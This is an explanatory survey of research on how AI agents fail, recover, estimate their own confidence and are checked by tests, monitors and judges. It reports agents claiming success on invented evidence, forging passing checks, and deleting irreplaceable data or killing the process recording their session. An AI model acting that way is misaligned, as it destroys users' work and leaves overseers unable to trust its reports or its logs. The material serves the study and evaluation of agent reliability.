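Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite containing a mistake. Their totals divide the 2,518 runs as follows:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | 779 |
| No first mistake found | 808 | 588 |

Of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake, 69.5 percent never recovered. In 38.5 percent, the agent never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6 percent it kept acting or declared the task finished without correcting the mistake. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature", which appeared in only 13.7 percent of the runs. Agents eventually noticed most first mistakes, usually after an error message, but they noticed only about one in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

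The 69.5 percent figure mostly reflects computer use, which accounted for about three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake. Agents solved the task in only 19 percent of those computer-use runs. They solved it in 72 percent of the software runs with a first mistake, even though they overlooked the mistake in 76 percent of them.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. A software agent can run the project's tests. A failing test leads it to change the code, and a passing test confirms that the change worked, even if the agent never recognises its original mistake. A computer-use agent may realise that something is wrong but have no comparable way to check whether its correction worked. The airline's refund agent would have a similar problem if the payment tool accepted any valid number, because it would receive the same confirmation for a wrong refund as for a right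 one.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether agents recovered from it. In software, they recovered 76 percent of the time whether or not they had noticed. In computer use, they recovered in 18 percent of runs when they noticed and 16 percent when they didn't. Pooling the two domains makes noticing look harmful, because agents noticed mistakes mostly in computer use, where they rarely recovered either way.

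The feedback explanation is plausible, but the domains differ in other ways. The published percentages imply that software agents solved about 76 percent of tasks when no mistake was found, only slightly more than the 72 percent they solved after making one. In computer use, the figures are about 50 and 19 percent. Software agents may have used test results to repair nearly all the damage, or many of their mistakes may have been minor. Minor mistakes would not fit the definition of a mistake as a step that leads away from any path to a solution.

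In some of the software runs, it is also hard to tell whether the agent noticed an error, because the harness, OpenHands, does not record the agent's reasoning separately. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples were smaller than those for the taxonomy. The overall pattern was the same in all four harnesses they examined.

### Failures without a turning point

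In 588 of the 1,367 failed runs (43 percent), Rahman and colleagues found no single mistake that explained the failure. They describe these failures as building up gradually through several weak decisions. Such failures made up half of the software failures, 43 percent of the computer-use failures and 28 percent of the science failures.

The definition of a mistake may also explain some of these cases, because each step is judged by what the agent knew at the time. If the airline's database lists the wrong fare, the agent can follow the policy correctly at every step and still pay the wrong refund, so the run fails even though no step counts as a mistake.

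Failed runs also often end without a visible sign of the failure. Annotators judged the last step correct in about 84 percent of failed software and computer-use runs, but runs with no wrong step at all inflate this figure. Without them, about 41 percent of software failures and 78 percent of computer-use failures still end on a correct step. A refund agent that has paid 205 dollars and then confirms the payment would be one such case.

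Solved runs can also contain serious errors. In some, the agent deleted data before reaching a passing result. Rahman and colleagues released their labels as a test called Traverse and trained a small model, Scout, to find the first mistake in a run.

### Early errors with late symptoms

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long an error stays hidden. They studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, covering seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled every label.

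Researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at about step 12, and the median first sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

Agents usually have less time to repair an error than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests. Zhao and colleagues measured the interval within each run and found a median of one step. The interval varied widely, though, and 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. The researchers could observe only whether an agent recovered, not whether it could have, so "recoverable" has a limited meaning here.

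In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output as success. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. At step 23, it tried to save the work to the repository and got a message that it was not in a repository.

Zhao and colleagues classified the decisive errors by what triggered them. In 57.9 percent, the information needed to avoid the error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it, or never checked. The most common single trigger was a false premise, at 30.7 percent. For example, one agent received the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and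 created it in the wrong place. Another 32.8 percent of decisive errors came from a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9.4 percent came mainly from obstacles in the environment.

Agents usually kept working after the point of no return. Only 18 percent of failed runs stopped soon after it. In 24 percent, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39 percent of all the steps wasted after that point. In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent claimed success on invented evidence at some stage, usually after the point of no return.

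In 71 percent of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, typically within five steps. Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in about 23 percent of solved computer-use runs, but they counted only mistakes that led away from a solution, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted any observable error.

Error signals appeared in about as many successful runs (74 percent) as failed ones (72 percent). Zhao and colleagues report that agents responded to a signal in 92 percent of successful runs but only 37 percent of failed ones, presumably counting only runs where a signal appeared. They conclude that recovery depends on acting on the signal. This is compatible with Rahman and colleagues' finding that noticing an error doesn't help, since an agent can acknowledge an error and carry on as before. But the comparison favours successful runs, because in failed runs a response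 counted only if it came before the point of no return, and the first signal often appeared after that point.

The two studies are not independent and may have analysed many of the same failures. About 71 percent of Zhao and colleagues' runs came from public traces released with *CodeTracer*, a dataset that Rahman and colleagues also used.

### Contradicting evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. Most of the runs involved questions that require web research. For each run, they recorded where the error began, which part of the agents' state carried it forward, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

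In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median error began 18 percent of the way through, and the wrong output typically appeared after a further 67 percent of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42 percent of the errors began as bad decisions on adequate information, 26 percent as inventions, and 11 percent as observations that an agent misread or dropped.

In the same 88 runs, human annotators had marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have saved the run. The origin that Wang and colleagues identified was the decisive step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When the origin came earlier, the false assumption that the agent acted on at the decisive step was usually already in the plan or list of facts.

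In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), something in the trace contradicted the error before the final failure. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88 percent), an agent had the evidence but continued anyway. The agent never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs and acknowledged it in the other 19. For example, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

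Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong belief, but none removed all of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and chose a different action, but kept the assumption that had caused the loop. The loop then returned in another form.

These figures have two limits. The language model Claude did all the annotation, and its labels were not checked for agreement with human ones. The sample also contains only failed runs. If an agent had removed the wrong belief in time, its run might well have succeeded and never entered the sample. The absence of successful responses therefore does not mean that agents cannot recover, and Rahman et al. and Zhao et al. both found many that did.

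### A false belief and 81 turns of waiting

The run in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows how an error can spread through steps that look unremarkable. Wang and colleagues analysed this run in the same way, though it is not one of the 95. The error began when the agent decided to rename the account. The agent then sent its question to the wrong colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and proceeded as if it had asked Alex. Two later observations contained evidence that it had not, but the agent did not use them. It waited for 81 turns, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

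Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Each step it spent waiting would have made sense if Alex had received the question. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would have removed the false belief, but the account would have kept its new name.

When several agents work together, they can also pass false information to each other in messages. In about a fifth of the CaptainAgent system's runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task instead of the real question. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put faults into agents' messages. Systems arranged as a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3 percent of tasks, compared with 53 percent for a flat arrangement, where the correct information could still arrive by another route.

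### Why a symptom label does not name a cause

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts derived its 14 failure modes by reading traces, and a language model then applied them on a larger scale. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the collection at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. MAST has three categories:

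| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
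| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

MAST gives developers a common vocabulary for failures and lets them compare two systems by counting how often each failure mode occurs. However, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several modes, such as losing the conversation history, depend on agents sharing a process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context.

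The modes also describe how a failure looks, which may reveal little about its cause. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to their 95 runs and compared them with the origins. "Incorrect verification", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines as wrongly validating an erroneous output, applied to 44 runs. The errors in those runs had begun in five different ways:

| Origin of the error that the check missed | Runs |
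|---|---|
| Bad decision on adequate information | 16 |
| Invented fact or result | 16 |
| Corrupted handover between agents | 6 |
| Misread or dropped observation | 4 |
| Defective task description | 2 |

Suppose the airline adds a second agent to check refunds, and it approves 205 dollars for the couple. This would be labeled "incorrect verification" whichever of three earlier errors led to it. If the first agent misread the number of passengers, the checker needed to look at the booking. If the first agent never looked up the booking, the checker needed to ask where the number came from. If the manager passed on the wrong customer's request, the amount might even be right for the booking the checker examined.

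The same kind of fault can also lead to different failure modes. A bad decision during planning was among the three most frequent origins of all ten common modes, so it can appear as a repeated step in one run and as a premature stop in another.

However, Claude assigned both the modes and the origins, and random labelling errors would also spread each mode over several origins, so modes and origins may be more closely related than the counts suggest. The individual cases are better evidence than the counts. The agent that built its website in the wrong directory would probably count as "checking too little or not at all" under MAST. But Zhao and colleagues identify the agent's unchecked belief that a command with no output had worked, which suggests a specific check, printing the current directory before writing any files.

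## Whether an agent can tell that it is wrong

If the agent that built its website in the wrong directory had estimated its chance of success at 30 percent, somebody could have checked the run before it ended. Such a warning is useful only if an agent's confidence is lower on the runs that fail. An agent that finds an error must repair it or hand the case to a person.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

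Suppose an airline's agent handles 100 refunds, gets 80 right and gives a confidence for each.

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. An evaluator sorts the $N$ tasks into bins by confidence. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ tasks, the evaluator compares the mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with the share of successes $\bar{y}_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b|$$

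Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if the separation is perfect.

The Brier score is the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence on task $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

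| | Agent C: always 80% | Agent D: 95% on successes, 85% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.147 |

Discrimination helps the airline decide which refunds to check. If it checks every refund where agent D's confidence is below 90 percent, it finds all 20 errors without checking any correct refunds. The airline can use agent C's perfectly calibrated confidence to predict 20 errors in 100 refunds, but not to find them. It can also use past results to correct agent D's calibration, by reading 95 percent as 100 and 85 percent as 0. Rescaling agent C's confidence would not help the airline find the errors, because agent C has the same confidence in every refund.

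The Brier score barely distinguishes the two agents. Calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. With bins 20 points wide, all of agent D's answers fall into one bin and its calibration error drops from 0.21 to 0.13.

### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in recent models, most clearly in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench but not on GAIA's open-ended questions, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The researchers suggest that the simulated customer's replies give an agent clues about whether it has succeeded, while difficulties on the open web are harder to anticipate.

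The improvements started from a low level. Every agent was still heavily overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models did modestly better, but on GAIA Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, AUROC ranges from 0.54, for the most accurate agent, to 0.75.

Faulty answer keys can make an agent look overconfident, because correct solutions it was confident in are marked wrong. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors.

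### Asking before, during and after a run

Rabanser and colleagues measured each agent's confidence by asking it for a number from 0 to 100 after it had finished. They chose this method because users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal signals. In the prompt, they told the agent to consider whether it had encountered errors, completed the necessary steps and used reliable information. A refund agent that misread two passengers as one could conclude that it had encountered no errors, completed every step and used reliable information, since every tool worked and the payment went through.

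Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether it matters when and how an agent is asked to estimate success. They ran three models on 100 software tasks and had another agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success. Before the run, this agent could read the code but not execute it. After the run, it also saw the finished change to the code (the patch). In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

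| Model | Actual success | Mean confidence afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models distinguished successful runs from failed ones slightly better in estimates made beforehand than in the ordinary review afterwards, though with 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one task, about a dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent put its chance of success at 45 percent beforehand because it did not know the setting's exact name. After seeing the patch, the reviewer put it at 82 percent, but the patch failed. But an estimate made beforehand can't reflect anything that goes wrong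 during the run.

Searching for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24, at about twice the cost. GPT's confidence fell almost equally on successes and failures, so its estimates were lower but no better at distinguishing the two. Rescaling the estimates made without the search to fit actual success rates reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on failures, which would be an improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

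The researchers also asked for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Confidence fell during 97 percent of Claude's runs and 71 percent of GPT's, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

### Agreement between runs and signals inside the model

Another method is to have the agent answer several times and measure how often the answers match. Like a vote, this misses any mistake the agent makes every time. If the airline uses this method for refunds, it should have the agent repeat only the calculation, not the payment.

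Agreement between models can be equally misleading. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates before the run, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right.

People who run a model themselves can examine the probabilities it assigns to each token. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, and it is low when they concentrate on one token. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared entropy with stated confidence in a small model on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. Low entropy was the better predictor of success in all three. After Hathidara trained the model to state its confidence, stated confidence became the better predictor. In the text games and shopping tasks, entropy became worse than chance, because the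 model's token probabilities were most concentrated on steps in runs that failed. A model can be almost certain of the next digit in a sum even if it started from the wrong passenger count.

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, trained probes on two open models doing software tasks. The probes identified the code repository almost perfectly, but early in a run they barely distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task, with average AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513, where 0.5 is chance.

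No signal from inside the model covers everything that can go wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that unreliable tools and changing environments add uncertainty that cannot be estimated by examining the model. In their tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence was not consistently a better predictor than the step number alone.

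Lin and colleagues also show that good calibration at every step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole run. Suppose a procedure has two steps, each with a stated confidence of 90 percent and each correct in 90 percent of runs. How often both steps succeed depends on how their errors overlap. They both succeed in 81 percent of runs if the errors are independent, 90 percent if the errors always fall in the same runs, and 80 percent if they never do.

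### Hard tasks and failing runs

Several published monitors predict from a partial trace whether an agent will fail, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that these monitors mostly detect hard tasks. In their example, an agent attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs and assigns each task its known failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every run gets the same score.

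In the collections studied, over 99.93 percent of the success–failure pairs behind the overall AUROC came from different tasks or different models. Among runs of the same task by the same model, early predictions were weak. On one large set of software runs, AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. On another set, from a stronger model, it stayed near chance (0.5) throughout. Among 17 models in a third set, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model (0.83), while predictions for the two strongest were no better than chance (0.44 and 0.49). Those models differ in more than strength, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that better agents will be easier to monitor.

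Some earlier results also depended on knowing how long a run would last, which nobody knows during a live run. For example, a check "a quarter of the way through" requires the run's total length. One monitor's AUROC was 0.63 at such a point but 0.57 at a fixed turn, when it had seen a similar amount of the run. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during runs have the same limitation.

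Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. Hathidara rewarded a model with $1-(c-Y)^2$ at each step, where $c$ was its stated confidence and $Y$ was 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. On the household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent gave lower confidence on tasks it would fail. Distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task remained harder, with some early signal in the text games.

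Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens. With tasks taken in rotation, 53 were solved, compared with 162 when tasks were chosen by token use and another model's success rates. Stopping doubtful runs early would have helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task had been about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

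That requirement applies when the goal is to save computation, because each false alarm throws away a run that would have succeeded. An airline that only pauses a payment so that a clerk can check it could tolerate more false alarms, and so could use a weaker signal.

### Correcting errors without outside help

Research from 2023 was pessimistic about models correcting themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. *Are You Sure?* (2023) notes that such reviews could make the answers worse. The difficulty seemed to be finding the mistake. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) concluded that models could correct a mistake once they knew where it was. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*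 (2024) describes work in which models missed mistakes even in the simplest cases.

Outside feedback helped. Models wrote better code when they saw the results of running it, and tests similarly helped the software agents studied by Rahman and colleagues recover. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* also argues for comparing self-correction with a vote among several answers, because each review takes a model call that could produce a fresh answer instead.

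In Sinha and colleagues' tests, earlier errors did not make reasoning models (also called thinking models) less accurate, but rechecking sometimes introduced new errors. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than other models, but on GAIA their confidence did not predict success significantly better than other models' confidence did.

### ParaRecover

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) directly tests whether models can recover from errors. Each of its 10,626 cases gives a model a plan that has already gone wrong and the latest tool results. The plan is a graph of subtasks, some of which can run at the same time. The model has to write a diagnosis and revise the plan. In the easier cases the error comes from the previous round, while in the harder ones errors have spread over several rounds or new errors have appeared alongside them.

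The scoring uses 15 criteria, five each for the plan's structure, the diagnosis and the repair. One repair criterion is $S \times \min(1, G/T)$, where $S$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the smallest number of rounds needed and $T$ is the number taken. An agent that takes eight rounds over a four-round task scores 0.5. These are results for the harder cases, with scores out of 100:

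| Model | Tasks completed | Plan structure | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 70.4 | 76.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 55.2 | 80.8 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 93% | 71.0 | 73.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, thinking | 94% | 71.5 | 72.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 44.9 | 40.4 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest diagnosis score of any model, but its repair score was much lower, so locating an error no longer seems to be the only obstacle. Thinking made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-flash. Both models that Guan and colleagues examined by error type had the most trouble diagnosing redundant calls, which cause no visible failure. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that agents rarely noticed a first mistake when nothing was visibly broken.

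The best model's average score is 30 points above the worst model's, but their completion rates differ by only about five points. In these simulated tasks, a poor repair mostly adds extra rounds, whereas an agent that has already paid the wrong refund can't simply try again. The test also prompts the agent for a diagnosis every time, so it doesn't show whether an agent would look for an error unprompted. DeepSeek-V4-flash in thinking mode, one of the models tested, judged 13 of the 15 criteria. Its marks exactly matched human ones 81 percent of the time, and GPT-4o gave similar scores as a second judge.

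### Handing doubtful cases to a person

An agent that cannot repair an error can still pass the case on. In the simplest form of deferral, the airline sets a confidence threshold, lets the agent settle the cases above it and hands the others to a clerk. Let $a$ be the agent's success rate, $s$ the share of its successes above the threshold and $f$ the share of its failures above it. Then

$$\text{share kept} = as + (1-a)f \qquad\qquad \text{error rate among those kept} = \frac{(1-a)f}{as+(1-a)f}$$

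Suppose the agent gets 80 of 100 refunds right, and its confidence is above the threshold for 75 percent of the refunds it gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. If confidence is recorded only as above or below the threshold, the agent's AUROC is about 0.68, within the range on Princeton's tracker.

| Method | Refunds handed back | Errors among those kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
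| No deferral | 0 | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Random choice | 32 | about 14 of 68 | 20% |
| Threshold, AUROC 0.68 | 32 | 8 of 68 | 12% |
| Threshold, agent D | 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% |

The clerk takes on almost a third of the work, and one in eight or nine of the remaining refunds is still wrong. Lowering that error rate to 1 percent while keeping the same successes above the threshold would require reducing the share of failures above it from 40 percent to no more than about 3 percent.

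Rabanser and colleagues measured how accuracy changed as they dropped the least confident answers. On GAIA, most models improved modestly. On τ-bench, this worked no better than dropping answers at random for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The τ-bench set is small, but it is the closest of these tests to the refund example. For most of these models, an airline that sent the least confident refund decisions to a clerk would have done no better than choosing them at random.

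A threshold can also let most failures through if the agent's confidence is high in every case. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, a threshold of 70 percent would have accepted 72 percent of the failed patches after an ordinary review and 45 percent after a search for bugs. The airline therefore has to set its threshold using past cases with known results, and reset it when the model or the mix of requests changes. It also has to ask the agent how confident it is before the agent calls the refund tool. If it asks at the end of the run, as in the Princeton tests, the clerk can only use a low answer to decide which payments to try to recover.

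## Judging whether a finished run succeeded

An agent's confidence doesn't reliably show which refunds it got wrong, so an airline needs another way to decide whether a finished run succeeded. It can test the result with a program, compare the final database with the expected one, apply rules to the trace, or have a language model judge the trace. Each method misses some errors, and a run that passes may still have done damage along the way.

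### Four ways to check a refund

An executable test is a program that checks some property of the result, such as whether repaired software now works. A database comparison requires somebody to prepare the correct final database in advance. A rule on the trace is a program that checks which steps the agent took and in what order. A judge reads the trace alongside the policy and gives a verdict. In the airline example, where a couple should get back 370 dollars, each method catches one error and passes another:

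| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test that recomputes the refund from the cancelled booking | The agent pays 445 dollars | The agent cancels the couple's other trip and pays the right refund for that one |
| Comparison with the expected final database | The agent cancels the other trip | The agent pays 370 dollars without waiting for a yes |
| Rule that a message containing "yes" must come before the payment | The agent pays without waiting for a yes | The agent reads two passengers as one, quotes 205 dollars and gets a yes |
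| Judge | The customer writes "yes, but let me ask my husband first" and the agent pays | The judge accepts the agent's note of one passenger without comparing it with the booking |

The rule misses the misread passenger count, and the judge may too, but the executable test would catch it because it takes the count from the booking record. An airline can therefore use programs to check whatever they can and use the judge for questions of meaning, such as whether the customer agreed.

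Checks can also reject correct work. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis task that asked for average prices without saying how to round them. The agent answered 400.75, the answer key had 400.7475035663338, and the benchmark marked the answer wrong.

### What a judge has to see

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with the results of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, which mostly uses database checks. The main set contained about 3,700 customer-service runs. In one version, the judge played a supervisor who could see the customer's goal and every tool call. In the other, it played a customer and saw only the conversation. Three people also rated how satisfying they found each conversation in a separate sample of 150.

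| Rater | Failures among all runs rated | Failures among runs rated well |
|---|---|---|
| Judge as supervisor | 40.2% | 20.0% |
| Judge as customer | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Three people rating satisfaction | 57.3% | 57.5% |

Runs that the supervisor approved were half as likely to have failed as runs overall, while people's satisfaction was unrelated to whether a run had failed. People rated one conversation 4.6 out of 7 even though it broke off in the middle of the task and achieved nothing. That was the highest rating of any version that the researchers had deliberately degraded. A polite agent that refunds $205 instead of $370 could likewise satisfy a customer who hasn't checked the amount.

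Developers also use judges to choose between agents. The supervisor's ranking of 25 model configurations closely matched the benchmark's, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two configurations' success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, it ranked the worse one higher 31 percent of the time. Averaging four judges gave the same error rate, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When the judge left out pairs whose scores were too close to call, its error rate on the remaining pairs fell to 14.8 percent.

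### Damage in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues audited all 2,518 of their runs for unsafe actions, including the 1,151 in which the agent solved its task. In one solved run, the disk filled up while the agent was building a project. To make room, the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. Another agent deleted its environment's installed packages, and a third killed the process that was recording its session.

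The audit found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75 percent were irreversible, and in 97 percent the agent acknowledged no risk. More than half occurred at steps labeled correct. These step-by-step labels concern progress on the task, and deleting a directory to free disk space can count as progress.

A scan for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77 percent of these actions. A command that clears a temporary folder can look the same as one that deletes the only copy of an experiment, so a reader needs the rest of the trace to tell them apart.

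These figures depend on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the 65 actions and also decided whether each was necessary. It may have been less likely to call an action unsafe if it judged that the task required it, which would help explain why it found none of the 65 necessary. A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, disagreed with it more on safety than on any other question. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 of the solved runs (0.3 to 1.2 percent) contained an irreversible, destructive action. Both judges come from Google, so they may have missed some of the same actions.

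Rahman and colleagues also found that some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-like tasks that had no automatic check to expose it.

An outcome check can cover more than the requested result. If the airline checks the whole database, it will notice that the agent cancelled a second booking by mistake, but it will miss an email to the wrong customer because the database doesn't record emails.

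### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge for agents that use websites by clicking and typing. Their Universal Verifier divides the judging into many separate calls to a language model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests. It works as follows:

1. A model writes criteria for success from the task alone, before any model sees the run. When earlier versions wrote and scored the criteria in a single call, they fitted the criteria to what the agent had done.
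2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the program selects the most relevant ones for each. The evidence can therefore come from any part of the run.
3. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots and drops criteria that turn out not to apply, such as the price of a seat on a flight that does not exist.
4. A model scores the run from the agent's text and actions, and again with the screenshots. If they conflict, the screenshots override the agent's claims. One agent reported a 6.2 percent improvement from a research paper, but the page it had opened gave 2.8 percent.
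5. A model searches the run for side effects that nobody requested. For example, one agent only had to compare the shipping costs of a coolant sensor, but it also put the sensor in the shopping cart.
6. The program calculates a process score, and a model decides separately whether the user would consider the task done.
7. A model classifies each failure and identifies the step where it occurred.

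Whether a run passes can depend heavily on how the criteria are written. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An earlier version of the criteria also required ticket prices and web links, which nobody had asked for. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that version, but scored 5 out of 6 and passed under the improved criteria. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the increase in the verifier's agreement with people to better criteria.

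The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned on the criteria that apply:

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}$$

A process score of at least 0.8 counts as a success, and the outcome is judged yes or no. The two judgments can differ when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. If the airline's payment tool is down and the agent reports this clearly, the agent can earn full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure. The airline then knows to repair the tool, not the agent.

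The verifier also avoids penalising one mistake several times. An agent that misreads the number of passengers would lose points for the count, but not for an amount calculated correctly from it. The outcome would still be a failure because the customer gets the wrong amount.

Judging this thoroughly took 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. The same principle could apply to a refund agent's trace, which contains tool results instead of screenshots. A judge that ranked the booking record above the agent's notes would have a good chance of catching the missing passenger.

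### How closely the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebJudge and the one from the WebVoyager benchmark. They used 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by annotators from an outside company, Browserbase. Each cell gives the in-house result first, and kappa again measures agreement beyond chance:

| Judge | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Kappa with people |
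|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |

In the paper, a "false positive" is a failed run that the judge passes. The Universal Verifier's false-positive rates are 1 and 8 percent, but it also rejects almost a third of successful runs.

The older judges used older models. When the researchers switched WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses, the share of failed in-house runs it passed fell from 45 to 10 percent, but the share of successful ones it rejected rose from 24 to 44 percent. The stricter model accounts for much of the drop in false positives, while the verifier's design seems to explain why it also rejects fewer successful runs.

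The outside annotators' final labels overstate how well the verifier agrees with people, because the annotators chose them after reading its verdict and reasons. The labels they gave before seeing the verdict agree with it much less. The verifier rejected 62 percent of the runs they had first labeled successful, and kappa was only 0.39. Two annotators' initial labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore does not hold for these independent labels.

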